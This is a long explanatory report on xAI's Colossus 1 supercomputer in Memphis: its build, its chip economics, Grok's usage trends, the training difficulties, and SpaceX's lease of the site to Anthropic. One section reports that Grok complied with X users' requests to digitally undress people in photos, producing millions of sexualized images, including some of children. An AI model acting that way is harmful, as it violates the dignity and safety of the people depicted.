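# How xAI went from training Grok on Colossus 1 to renting out its computing power

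## What Colossus 1 was built to do, 2024 to early 2026

Colossus 1 is a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, built it in 2024 to train Grok, a chatbot that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. By May 2026 it had about 220,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, and some 300 megawatts of power. That month SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, leased the whole supercomputer to Anthropic.

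### Why xAI stopped renting

xAI started out as a tenant itself. It rented Nvidia chips from the cloud provider Oracle, and in 2024 the two companies discussed expanding that arrangement into a $10 billion deal. The talks had collapsed by July, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024). Time was one sticking point: Musk wanted the new site sooner than Oracle thought anyone could build it, wrote Peers, in *Oracle Loses Out to Musk's Impatience*, a column for the technology news site The Information.

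Musk gave his own reasons in a post on X, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *xAI drops plans for $10bn Oracle cloud expansion*. xAI had released its first Grok model only in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, and he argued that it could catch up only by moving faster than every other AI company. To do that, he wrote, "we must have our own hands on the steering wheel". He added that xAI had trained Grok 2 on 24,000 of Oracle's H100s, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, though a Fortune report from that September puts the number nearer 15,000. He planned to train the next model on a machine with 100,000 H100s.

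Wanting speed was reasonable, but owning a data center carries a risk that Musk didn't mention in his post. If its model disappoints, an owner still has loans to repay and has to find another use for the building and chips, whereas a tenant can let its contract lapse.

### Training, inference and why the difference matters

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. Training means finding good values for those numbers. In simplified terms, each GPU takes a different batch of text, makes predictions, and calculates how the parameters should change to improve them. The GPUs then combine their changes and update the model together before any of them starts the next batch. A training run repeats this cycle a huge number of times.

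Because every cycle ends with that exchange, the chips have to work in step. If one GPU runs slowly or one network link jams, the rest wait. This is why a training cluster needs an expensive network, and why builders prefer to put the chips in one place. Nvidia, which supplied the network for Colossus 1, claimed 95% data throughput for its product, against 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale.

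Musk has said the site's power draw jumps by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second as the GPUs start and stop computing together. xAI installed large Tesla batteries to smooth out the swings.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, defines inference as the process by which a trained model generates outputs from new data. Grok does this whenever it answers a question. The model's parameters no longer change, and each question is a separate job that one server, or a handful for a big model, can finish. A server in the next hall can be slower, older or switched off without affecting the answer. Inference therefore tolerates uneven hardware much better than training does, and a cluster that performs disappointingly in training may still work well for inference.

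### A factory, 122 days and then 92 more

In March 2024 xAI leased an empty factory in southwest Memphis where Electrolux had made home appliances. The factory is a single building with 785,000 square feet of space, according to Measured AI's June 2026 overview, *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Using an existing building saved a great deal of time. SpaceX says the industry benchmark for opening a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site is about two years, and xAI writes in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it was told its own project would take 24 months.

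Building Colossus 1 took 122 days. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that all 100,000 H100s were online, and according to Nvidia (2024), training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computing systems, describes four halls with 25,000 GPUs in each. He also repeats an unconfirmed rumor that the halls were not meant to run as a single system, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's and Nvidia's descriptions of one cluster.

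xAI also didn't wait for enough grid power. In July 2024 the site had 8 megawatts from the grid, by Lockwood's account, and the substation could supply 50 at most. The local utility expected the machine to need up to 150. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers, and a 150-megawatt grid connection followed in May 2025. In *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*, Wittenberg (2026) reported for E&E News that more than 30 of those turbines ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits. Environmental groups argue in a lawsuit that this broke the law.

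xAI then doubled the machine to 200,000 GPUs, in what it counts as another 92 days. These numbers deserve a little care. The company's own timeline runs for 276 days, from breaking ground in May 2024 to full scale in February 2025, and 122 plus 92 makes only 214. About two months fall outside both counts. Nvidia was already describing the doubling as under way in late October, which is more than 92 days before February, so the shorter figure probably leaves out some of the preparation. None of this changes the main point. Nine months for 200,000 GPUs was extraordinarily fast.

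xAI later added a smaller batch of newer chips to the original ones. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still ranked Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational cluster of its kind. The ranking excluded Google because it trains models across several data centers at once.

### The Grok models that came out of it

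xAI built Colossus 1 with one model in mind. "The Memphis cluster will train Musk's third generation of Grok," wrote Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, the Fortune report mentioned above, and Musk hoped at the time to release Grok 3 by December. It arrived in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Colossus 2, the company's next site, was not yet ready for large training runs, so xAI almost certainly trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1 as well. Grok 5 is a different matter: SpaceX has told investors that it is training that model at Colossus 2.

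xAI therefore made its best models on Colossus 1 only from the summer of 2024 until around the end of 2025.

### How a neocloud earns its money

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave and Nebius are the best-known examples. Neoclouds buy GPUs, usually with borrowed money, install them in data centers, and charge customers to use them. Large customers normally reserve a block of chips and pay by the month. To compare prices, the industry converts them to a rate per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour.

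SpaceX's prospectus contains the ingredients for a rough calculation. In estimating the size of the market, the company used a rent of $3.33 per GPU-hour, the median among neoclouds in 2025, and assumed that the chips are in use 80% of the time. (It took the 80% from an electrical installation standard, so it is not evidence about how many chips neoclouds actually manage to rent out.) On those numbers one GPU brings in about $23,300 a year:

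$3.33 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ $23,300

For 100,000 GPUs that comes to $2.3 billion.

The neocloud has to pay for power out of the rent. SpaceX assumes 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overhead. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, running one chip all year costs a bit under $1,000. That is only a small part of the rent, even though power is hard to get.

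The chips are the major expense. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, has raised money to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. SpaceX treats these deals as debt, which Measured AI puts at about $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026. Another lease, from April, commits the company to pay $6.6 billion over five years. The payments are due whether or not the chips are in use.

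Meanwhile the chips lose value. Nvidia brings out a better generation every couple of years. The H100 and H200 are from the Hopper generation, and the GB200 and GB300 are from its successor, Blackwell. Once customers can rent the new chips, they will usually pay less for the old ones. If the rent in the example above fell by half, the income from each GPU would fall to about $11,700, but the loan payments would not change. A neocloud protects itself by getting customers to sign for several years, which moves some of the risk onto them. The length of a contract can therefore matter as much as the monthly price.

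A lab that sells its own model has many of the same costs as a neocloud but a different source of income. xAI charges for Grok subscriptions and for developers' access to its models, and it sells advertising on X. The going rate per GPU-hour doesn't limit what it can earn, so each chip can bring in far more than it would if rented out when millions of people want the model, but very little when they don't. A neocloud gives up that upside, but its income doesn't depend on whose model is winning, as long as somebody wants the chips and can pay for them.

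### Colossus 2 and the sale to SpaceX

xAI started on a successor almost as soon as it had finished doubling the first machine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues date the start of Colossus 2 to March 7, 2025, when xAI acquired a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis, along with two neighboring sites. Measured AI gives February 26 for the same purchase, at a price of $79.9 million. (The gap may just be the time between signing the deal and recording it.) By late August the SemiAnalysis team could count 119 cooling units in pictures of the site, enough for roughly 110,000 Blackwell chips.

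The new site also used an existing building and privately generated power, but on a larger scale. Its electricity comes from a gas plant that xAI set up across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX calls the data centers in both Memphis and Southaven COLOSSUS II, while some outside writers call the Southaven building Colossus 3. At the end of March 2026, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 1 gigawatt of computing power, with a little under a third of it at Colossus 1.

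SemiAnalysis estimated that all this would cost tens of billions of dollars. xAI could not cover that from its own sales. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI, which made the data centers part of a richer company that had an established rocket and satellite business and was preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX also gave investors a more ambitious reason for the merger, saying it wants to put AI computing on satellites, starting as early as 2028.

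xAI had bought X in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired the chatbot and the social network together. The legal entity was X.AI Holdings Corp. before SpaceX bought it and X.AI Holdings LLC afterward, and SpaceX uses "xAI" for both. SpaceX reports an "AI segment", which at the time of the prospectus covered Grok, X and the computing business. Because Musk controlled all of these companies, SpaceX restated its earlier results as if they had belonged together all along. The segment's 2025 revenue therefore includes X's advertising and is much higher than Grok's own revenue.

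By the spring of 2026, SpaceX had a newer, larger site for training Grok and an older one that had mostly served its original purpose. In a passage of the prospectus that the software developer Willison (2026) highlighted in May, SpaceX said it planned to use its computing power for its own AI products, including Grok 5, and to give outside customers access to some of the rest. In the June version, the company said it meant to sell to "a limited number of third party customers".

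## How much Grok was used before the lease

Many commentators took the lease as a sign that Grok had failed. A week after the announcement, Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, asked whether xAI was dropping out of the race to build the best models, and Gizmodo ran an article titled *Grok Is a Flop, But It May Not Matter to Elon Musk*. Such articles relied on a few figures from market-research firms, most of them about Grok's standalone app. Grok did lose users in the spring of 2026, but it still had far more than a year earlier, and the app is only one of the places where people use it.

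### Downloads, app users and web visits

Downloads of the Grok app fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, a drop of nearly 60%, according to AppMagic, a firm that estimates app-store activity. The Wall Street Journal published the estimate, which became the most widely quoted figure for Grok's use.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because they don't show how many people return to an app after installing it. Many people installed Grok and then stopped using it. The analytics firm Apptopia put its US churn, the share of users who stop opening the app, at 36% in the first quarter of 2026. Download figures can therefore make a month with a burst of curious newcomers look much better than it was, and the months after it much worse.

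Daily users are more informative. Similarweb, another firm that estimates traffic, had figures for both apps and websites, which Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reported on the day of the lease announcement:

| Worldwide, in millions | App users per day, March | App users per day, April | Web visits per day, March | Web visits per day, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
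| Grok | 13.9 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude | 16 | 23 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemini | 12.4 | 14.8 | 83.7 | 92.1 |
| ChatGPT | – | 244.9 | – | 183.7 |

Grok lost about an eighth of its daily app users in one month. In January it was the second most used chatbot app in the world by this measure, a long way behind ChatGPT. By April it was fifth, after Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had passed it.

In the same data, Grok's usage was falling from month to month but was still higher than a year earlier. Daily app users had risen 83.5% since April 2025, from roughly 6.6 million to 12.2 million, and web visits had risen 42.4%. Most of the more negative articles left out this yearly growth.

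App-store rankings show a similar pattern, though less precisely. Grok climbed the Apple and Google charts in January, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Could Undermine SpaceX IPO* (2026) reported on May 22 that it was not in the top 25, where Claude was second and Gemini third. The charts mostly reflect recent downloads, so they add little to AppMagic's count.

### A smaller share of a growing market

A product can lose market share while gaining users if its rivals grow faster. To know whether Grok gained or lost users, we need the size of the whole market as well as Grok's share. Apptopia publishes both for the United States, where it tracks daily users of the seven leading chatbot apps.

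Grok's share of daily US users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, while the whole market grew 152%, according to Apptopia data in Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*. Together, these figures mean that Grok's daily US users grew about 24-fold, though from a tiny base because the app was brand new in January 2025. ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% over the same year.

Then the direction changed. In the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Grok's share slips from 15.3% in February to 13.5% in March. The market grew 5% that month, which softens the blow a little:

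13.5 × 1.05 ÷ 15.3 ≈ 0.93

Grok lost about 7% of its daily US users and about 12% of its share in March. It still had roughly twice as many users as in September 2025, when its share was 8%.

ChatGPT, like Grok, lost daily users in March, and its market share fell below 40% for the first time. Claude grew the most, with daily users up 167% in a single month. In April the whole US market shrank by 1.5%, and the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) lists Gemini and Claude as the only apps that had grown consistently in 2026. By then Claude had 13.1% of the market, up from 1.5% in January, and Gemini was steady at about 25%.

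The Decoder reported from Similarweb data that Grok's share of chatbot website traffic stayed flat at around 3% over a year in which Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8%. Most of the share they gained came from ChatGPT.

The exact levels are not very reliable. These firms don't have the chatbot companies' own logs, so they estimate from samples and other indirect data, and their estimates can be very far apart. By Apptopia's March shares, ChatGPT had less than three times as many daily app users in the US as Grok. Similarweb put Grok's US app users at 1.4 million that month, which would leave ChatGPT with about 4 million. That is implausibly few, under 2% of the worldwide total that Similarweb gives it, so the two firms are evidently counting different things. Both show use rising strongly through the winter and falling in the spring, and this shared trend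 is more reliable than either firm's numbers.

Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* also reports that Grok's churn, though high, has fallen from 45% in the second quarter of 2025, and that the heaviest tenth of users had doubled their time in the app to nearly two hours a day. Worldwide daily use rose 56% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. These are quarterly averages, though, so a strong January and February can hide a weak March.

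### What the trackers miss and what SpaceX told investors

All of these estimates leave out the use of Grok inside X, where it is most visible. X has a version of the chatbot built in, and anyone there can tag Grok under a post and get a reply. App trackers count these people as X users. The undercount may be large, and it is larger for Grok than for Claude, which has no social network attached. Gemini is also undercounted, since Google offers it through Android and Search to people who never install the app.

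SpaceX has data on activity inside X, and its prospectus gives a broader count of about 117 million Grok users in the month to March 31, 2026. SpaceX says it identifies Grok users by the source of the requests that reach its servers. It counts only people who have a registered account on X or Grok and used Grok at least once in 30 days.

The prospectus also reports "approximately 550 million monthly active AI users across Grok and X". Calling them all AI users is generous, because the figure includes everyone who opened X, and by SpaceX's own count nearly four in five didn't use Grok that month. Social Media Today made a similar calculation and put Grok's share at around 21%.

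ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is eight times Grok's monthly count, and the true gap is wider because a weekly count leaves out people who use a service less often.

SpaceX's total is monthly and includes X, while the outside estimates are daily and exclude it, so they don't contradict each other even though they leave different impressions. SpaceX's total also stops at the end of March, so it doesn't cover April's losses.

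The prospectus and the trackers differ most on paying subscribers. While downloads were falling, the number of people paying for Grok rose from about 0.9 million at the end of December to 1.9 million at the end of March. Some of that increase may come from SuperGrok Lite, a cheaper plan that is counted in the March figure but not in the December one, which covers only SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy. SpaceX doesn't say how many of the new subscribers chose Lite.

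Grok's 1.9 million subscribers are 1.6% of its 117 million users. In the Fortune article *Top analyst*, Osmonbekov (2026) compares that with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair to Grok, since another 4.4 million people pay for X's own subscriptions, which SpaceX says also give access to its latest models. Counting all of them would raise the rate to 5.4%, but many surely pay for other features of X, so the real rate is somewhere between the two.

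A much smaller percentage also circulated in May. Recon Analytics asked more than 260,000 Americans about their use of AI, and 0.174% said they paid for Grok, against 6% for ChatGPT. This is a share of everyone surveyed, not of Grok's users, so it doesn't conflict with the 1.6%. If the sample represents American adults, the survey result implies a bit under half a million US subscribers, which is compatible with 1.9 million worldwide. The comparison with ChatGPT is more damaging, since about 34 Americans were paying for ChatGPT for every one paying for Grok.

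### Businesses and developers

Grok was weakest among customers who use AI for work. Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see which AI products its customers buy, found that 3% of businesses paid for xAI's products, compared with about 40% each for Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Osmonbekov reported those numbers in mid-June, a few weeks after the lease. Ramp can't see free use or employees' personal accounts, and its customers aren't a cross-section of the economy. *Musk’s Grok Slumps While SpaceX Supplies Compute to Anthropic*, from Particle.news, cites a higher figure of about 7% of companies, from a survey by Enterprise Technology Research.

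The US government hardly used Grok either. In September 2025 xAI agreed to offer it to federal agencies for 42 cents each, but Reuters found that few had taken it up, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*. Price doesn't explain the low uptake, since Grok was nearly free.

According to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), engineers at Musk's SpaceX had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, and some people within xAI were writing code with Claude. Bloomberg cites anonymous sources and gives no numbers.

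Use fell most steeply among developers. OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models, publishes the volume in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Weekly use of xAI's models there grew to nearly 6 trillion tokens between August and November 2025, matching Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By April 2026 it had fallen to 0.6 trillion. The venture capitalist Tunguz, who highlighted the 90% fall, blamed competition from Chinese and American model makers.

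OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to change models because switching there takes almost no effort. Its figures also exclude developers who buy directly from xAI. Still, OpenRouter usage is the one measure on which Grok had clearly been a leader, and it lost that lead within about five months.

### Did the image scandal cause the fall?

In late December 2025, users of X began tagging Grok to make it digitally undress people in photographs, and it complied. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate a total of just over 3 million sexualized images, including images of men and children. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.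 X then restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users.

TechCrunch and other outlets linked Grok's loss of popularity to this episode, but the dates don't support the idea that people left in disgust. According to AppMagic, downloads peaked in January, at the height of the scandal, and Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings* described the app's popularity growing along with the uproar. Apptopia put Grok's share of daily US users at 15.2% in January and 15.3% in February, before the decline began in March.

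Perhaps the scandal drew people in, and they left once the image tools were no longer free. Social Media Today similarly wrote that the restrictions had apparently reduced the audience's interest. That explanation fits the fall in downloads reasonably well and might help explain why subscriptions doubled that quarter, since anyone who wanted the restricted features now had to pay. It fits daily use less well, because Apptopia's figures show no dip in February.

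The scandal also can't explain the growth that came before it. Grok's US share had been climbing since September, and its worldwide daily use rose 29% in the last quarter of 2025, nearly all of which preceded the scandal. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported in February that Grok had reached third place in the US, and called its path there complicated. The collapse on OpenRouter needs a separate explanation, because programmers had not been choosing Grok for its image generation.

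The scandal probably inflated the January peak, which made the later drop look larger. Claude's surge in March explains the decline in Grok's daily users that month at least as well, though none of these firms tracked whether Grok's users moved to Claude.

### The departures and the Cursor option

Grok's troubles in the spring coincided with upheaval inside xAI. The last two of the eleven researchers who co-founded xAI with Musk left within days of each other in March 2026, according to The Signal. About two weeks earlier, Musk had complained that xAI's coding tools couldn't keep up with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. Executives from SpaceX and Tesla came in to assess the remaining staff and dismissed those who fell short.

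In April, SpaceX signed an agreement with Cursor, a San Francisco company whose popular programming tool relies on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing power, and the two companies would work together to improve Grok. SpaceX also got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If it decided against the purchase, it would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for Cursor's services.

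Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) presented the deal as part of an effort to catch up in AI coding. Tunguz more bluntly described it as a way to buy the distribution that xAI had failed to keep. SpaceX similarly told investors that Cursor would provide a new way to get its models to programmers, along with data on how they work that it could use in training.

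The deal is good evidence that Grok was weak in coding, which by 2026 was one of the most valuable uses of AI. But it also suggests that Musk was not giving up on Grok, because a company that planned to abandon its model would have had little reason to commit at least $10 billion to a partnership intended to improve it.

### Low use and spare chips

Peers argued in *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm* that the simplest explanation for xAI renting out chips was that Grok wasn't popular enough to need them. AI companies with leading models usually want every chip they can get.

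This is partly right, but the spring decline can't have freed up a whole supercomputer. Grok had more users in April 2026 than in April 2025, and probably needed more chips to serve them, especially as its heaviest users were spending twice as long in the app. But supply grew faster, as Colossus 2 more than tripled the computing power of xAI's own sites over roughly the same year. If xAI had a surplus for inference, it was mainly because the company had built for more demand than it got.

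The number of chips a company needs for training depends on how large a model it wants to make and how quickly, and hardly at all on how many people used the last one, so a lab with no customers could keep 200,000 GPUs busy. SpaceX's accounts suggest that most of its newer chips were meant for training. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI segment spent $1.47 billion more on research and development than a year earlier, and $908 million of that was depreciation on GPUs. The segment's cost of revenue, which includes the computing cost of serving subscribers, rose by only $5 million.

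Accounting categories don't show whether those chips were busy. SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own training and inference as well as for its customers, but it was selling shares at the time and had an incentive to say so. Grok's low use makes the claim plausible for inference. For training, it depends on whether xAI could do without Colossus 1 in particular. Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, said that SpaceX gave up the site because it had struggled to make it work for Grok.

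## Why Colossus 1 was hard to use for Grok

Musk says SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had already moved its training elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that the company had tried and failed to make the site part of a much larger training cluster. Both accounts can be true. The engineering problems Bloomberg described are real, but they explain less than many articles about the lease assumed.

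### Two explanations for the lease

Musk wrote on X that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quoted his posts the day after the announcement. Musk was in a position to know, but he didn't say when or why training had moved. He also had an incentive to present the old site as surplus rather than as a disappointment, because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public.

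Colossus 1 may not have been entirely surplus. The night before the announcement, xAI gave programmers less than two weeks' notice that it would shut down eight older models and variants, including Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running them at Colossus 1. If so, xAI was no longer training Grok there but was still using the site to answer users' questions, and it had to clear those models out before Anthropic could take over.

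*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), published by Bloomberg on June 12, reports that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three data center campuses at once. The company ran into delays when it connected Colossus 1 to the other two campuses, more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment made the delays worse, and Colossus 1's mixture of chips complicated the work further. SpaceX then decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more as a rental. This account comes entirely from anonymous sources and includes no measurements of the delays. SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

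Both accounts can be true. xAI almost certainly trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1 in 2025, so the site was usable for training on its own. If SpaceX later failed to connect it to the newer sites, moving all the training to Colossus 2 was an obvious next step. That would have left Colossus 1 spare, as Musk wrote, though he would have left out the reason. The Next Web's summary of the Bloomberg report rejected surplus capacity as an explanation, but Ludlow writes only that SpaceX wasn't fully using the site.

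SpaceX's filings offer some indirect support for Bloomberg's version. On March 30, five weeks before the lease, SpaceX confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which claimed that it was the first company with "a coherent, gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". Coherent here means that the chips can work together on one job. But the same draft puts the combined computing power of both Colossus sites at 0.7 gigawatts. "Gigawatt-scale" is a loose phrase, but it fits much better if SpaceX was counting the two sites as one cluster, an arrangement that Bloomberg's sources say didn't work. SpaceX kept the claim in its June prospectus. By then the total had reached 1.0 gigawatt, but nearly a third of that was at Colossus 1, which Anthropic was already renting.

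The engineering problems may explain why SpaceX gave up Colossus 1 first, but it must have had other reasons for renting out part of Colossus 2. Anthropic soon expanded into Colossus 2, as its chief compute officer disclosed in a post cited in The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, puts Anthropic's total at roughly 325,000 GPUs, about 100,000 more than Colossus 1 contains. The extra chips must have been at the newer sites, which SpaceX had built more uniformly and was using for Grok.

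### Ten miles of fiber

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second. Ludlow's sources complained of latency, but people often use the word for any network delay, including the wait for a large transfer to finish. The difference matters because more equipment can increase bandwidth but can't reduce latency below the time light takes to travel the distance.

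Light moves through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Ten miles is 16 kilometers, so a one-way trip takes:

16 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.00008 seconds, or 80 microseconds

Inside a single building, the trip takes a few microseconds at most. For some parts of training, 80 microseconds would be far too slow. When a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs share the arithmetic for each layer and swap results many times in every step, so engineers keep them in the same server or rack. GPUs at different sites can still combine their proposed changes to the model at the end of each step.

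Suppose one step of a large training run takes five seconds. Even if messages had to cross the 10-mile link 1,000 times, one after another, the travel time would add only 0.08 seconds to the step, or less than 2%.

The volume of data is a much bigger problem. Take an illustrative model with 1 trillion parameters, and allow 2 bytes for the proposed change to each. That makes 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Each site can add up the changes from its own GPUs first, but it still has to send the total to the other site:

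| Bandwidth between the sites | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds |

On the slowest of these links, the exchange would take 16 seconds, more than three times as long as the five-second computing step. Software can send the first results while the chips are still working on the rest, but the chips would still have to wait for most of the exchange. SpaceX expects its next models to grow toward multiple trillions of parameters, and the transfer times would grow in proportion.

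If the delays at Colossus 1 were serious, bandwidth was probably a bigger cause than distance. Ludlow's own explanation supports this, because he writes that older or lower-bandwidth links can slow a whole cluster. Distance alone doesn't rule out training, since Google trains models across several data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the master of this technique.

Distance can also slow data transfer indirectly, because computers often wait for confirmation that data has arrived before they send more. If the confirmation takes 160 microseconds instead of 5, a system designed for short cables may leave a fast link idle much of the time. Engineers can fix this with larger buffers and different settings, but that takes work, and SpaceX would have needed to do it across equipment of different ages.

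The network could be called "aging" even though it went into service in September 2024, because network equipment has been improving about as quickly as the chips. Nvidia's newest Blackwell systems, built around the GB300, have network connections of 800 gigabits per second for each GPU, twice the usual speed for an H100. Ludlow doesn't specify whether the old equipment was inside Colossus 1 or on the links between sites. In either case, the fast network that Nvidia had advertised for the original building would not have been enough to make three campuses work as one.

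### The cost of mixing chips

Colossus 1 has about 200,000 Hopper chips, which State of AI's *Compute Index* divides into 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that it also had about 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, while Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated roughly 20,000 in May 2026. Ludlow's sources also mentioned some older accelerators but didn't say which kind or how many.

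Mirae attributed the lease mainly to Colossus 1's mixture of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* summarizes the argument. xAI built the supercomputer in a hurry and installed whatever chips it could get. In training, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones to finish each step, which engineers call the straggler effect. This made Colossus 1 a poor training machine, but Mirae estimated that it could still earn as much as $6 billion a year from inference.

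The cover of SpaceX's June prospectus lists Mirae as an underwriter, one of the banks helping the company sell its shares, so Mirae had an interest in making the lease look sensible. Still, the straggler effect is real, and we can estimate its size.

Suppose a Hopper chip can do 1 unit of work per second and a Blackwell chip can do 2.5. If the work is divided equally among all the chips and each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, each Blackwell chip completes only 1 unit per second because it spends the rest of the time waiting.

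| Chips in the training job | Units per second with equal shares | Units per second with no waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Old site: 200,000 Hopper and 20,000 Blackwell | 220,000 | 250,000 |
| New site: 200,000 Blackwell | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Both sites together | 420,000 | 750,000 |

On its own, the old site delivers 88% of what its chips could do. With 30,000 Blackwell chips instead of 20,000, it would deliver 84%. The loss is noticeable but not ruinous, and xAI could have avoided it by giving the Blackwell chips a separate job. The Tom's Hardware headline that Colossus 1 "couldn't be used to train Grok" is too strong.

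Joining the sites, however, would reduce the total output. The new site alone processes 500,000 units per second, but the two together would process only 420,000. SpaceX would be using more than twice as many chips to do 16% less work, so on these assumptions it would do better to leave Colossus 1 out of the training run.

The chips don't have to get equal shares of the work, however. If each Hopper chip gets two training examples and each Blackwell chip gets five, they all finish at about the same time, and in the ideal case the combined cluster delivers the full 750,000 units. When the GPUs combine their results, the software has to weight each chip's contribution by the number of examples it processed, which is simple to do.

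Other parts of uneven splitting are harder. A Blackwell chip isn't 2.5 times as fast at everything, so a split that works for one part of the model may leave chips waiting in another. The two generations need differently tuned software, and the fastest Blackwell calculations use a compact number format that Hopper chips don't support. xAI would have had to maintain and debug two versions of its training system, and its engineers might reasonably have preferred to spend their time on Colossus 2.

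Uneven splitting also doesn't remove the need to send data between the sites. With the five-second steps from the earlier illustration, a 10-terabit link adds 1.6 seconds to each step if the software hides none of the delay. The combined output then falls from 750,000 to about 568,000 units per second:

750,000 × 5 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 568,000

That is only 14% better than the new site alone, even though the old site has more chips. If the exchange took 2.5 seconds, the whole gain would disappear. (SpaceX could also let each site train separately for many steps and combine the results less often. This needs far less bandwidth, but the model may learn a little less from the same data.)

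The penalty from mixing chip generations depends on the difference in their speeds and the proportions of each, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to say that the straggler effect becomes exponential at 220,000 chips. The risk that some chip or cable will fail or slow down does rise with the size of a cluster, even a perfectly uniform one. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance of stalling during a given step, a job on 10,000 chips would stall in about 1% of steps, and a job on 220,000 chips in about 20%.

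### What the 11% meant

In an internal memo, xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, called the company's chip efficiency "embarrassingly low", according to the AI news site ActuIA, citing Business Insider. The Information separately reported, citing a person who had seen the data, that xAI's Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been about 11% in the weeks before its report. Many articles about the lease also cited this figure.

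MFU is the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into useful work on the model. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of that work. For a standard language model in training, a good approximation is:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

The 6 is there because each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the software works out how to improve it.

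Training takes longer at a low MFU. At an MFU of 40%, 100,000 H100s with a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second each would take about 17 days to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At 11%, the same run would take 63 days.

A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. The published results listed by ActuIA are somewhat higher, at 43% for Meta's Llama 3, 46% for Google's PaLM and 55.2% for ByteDance's MegaScale, a system for training models on large clusters.

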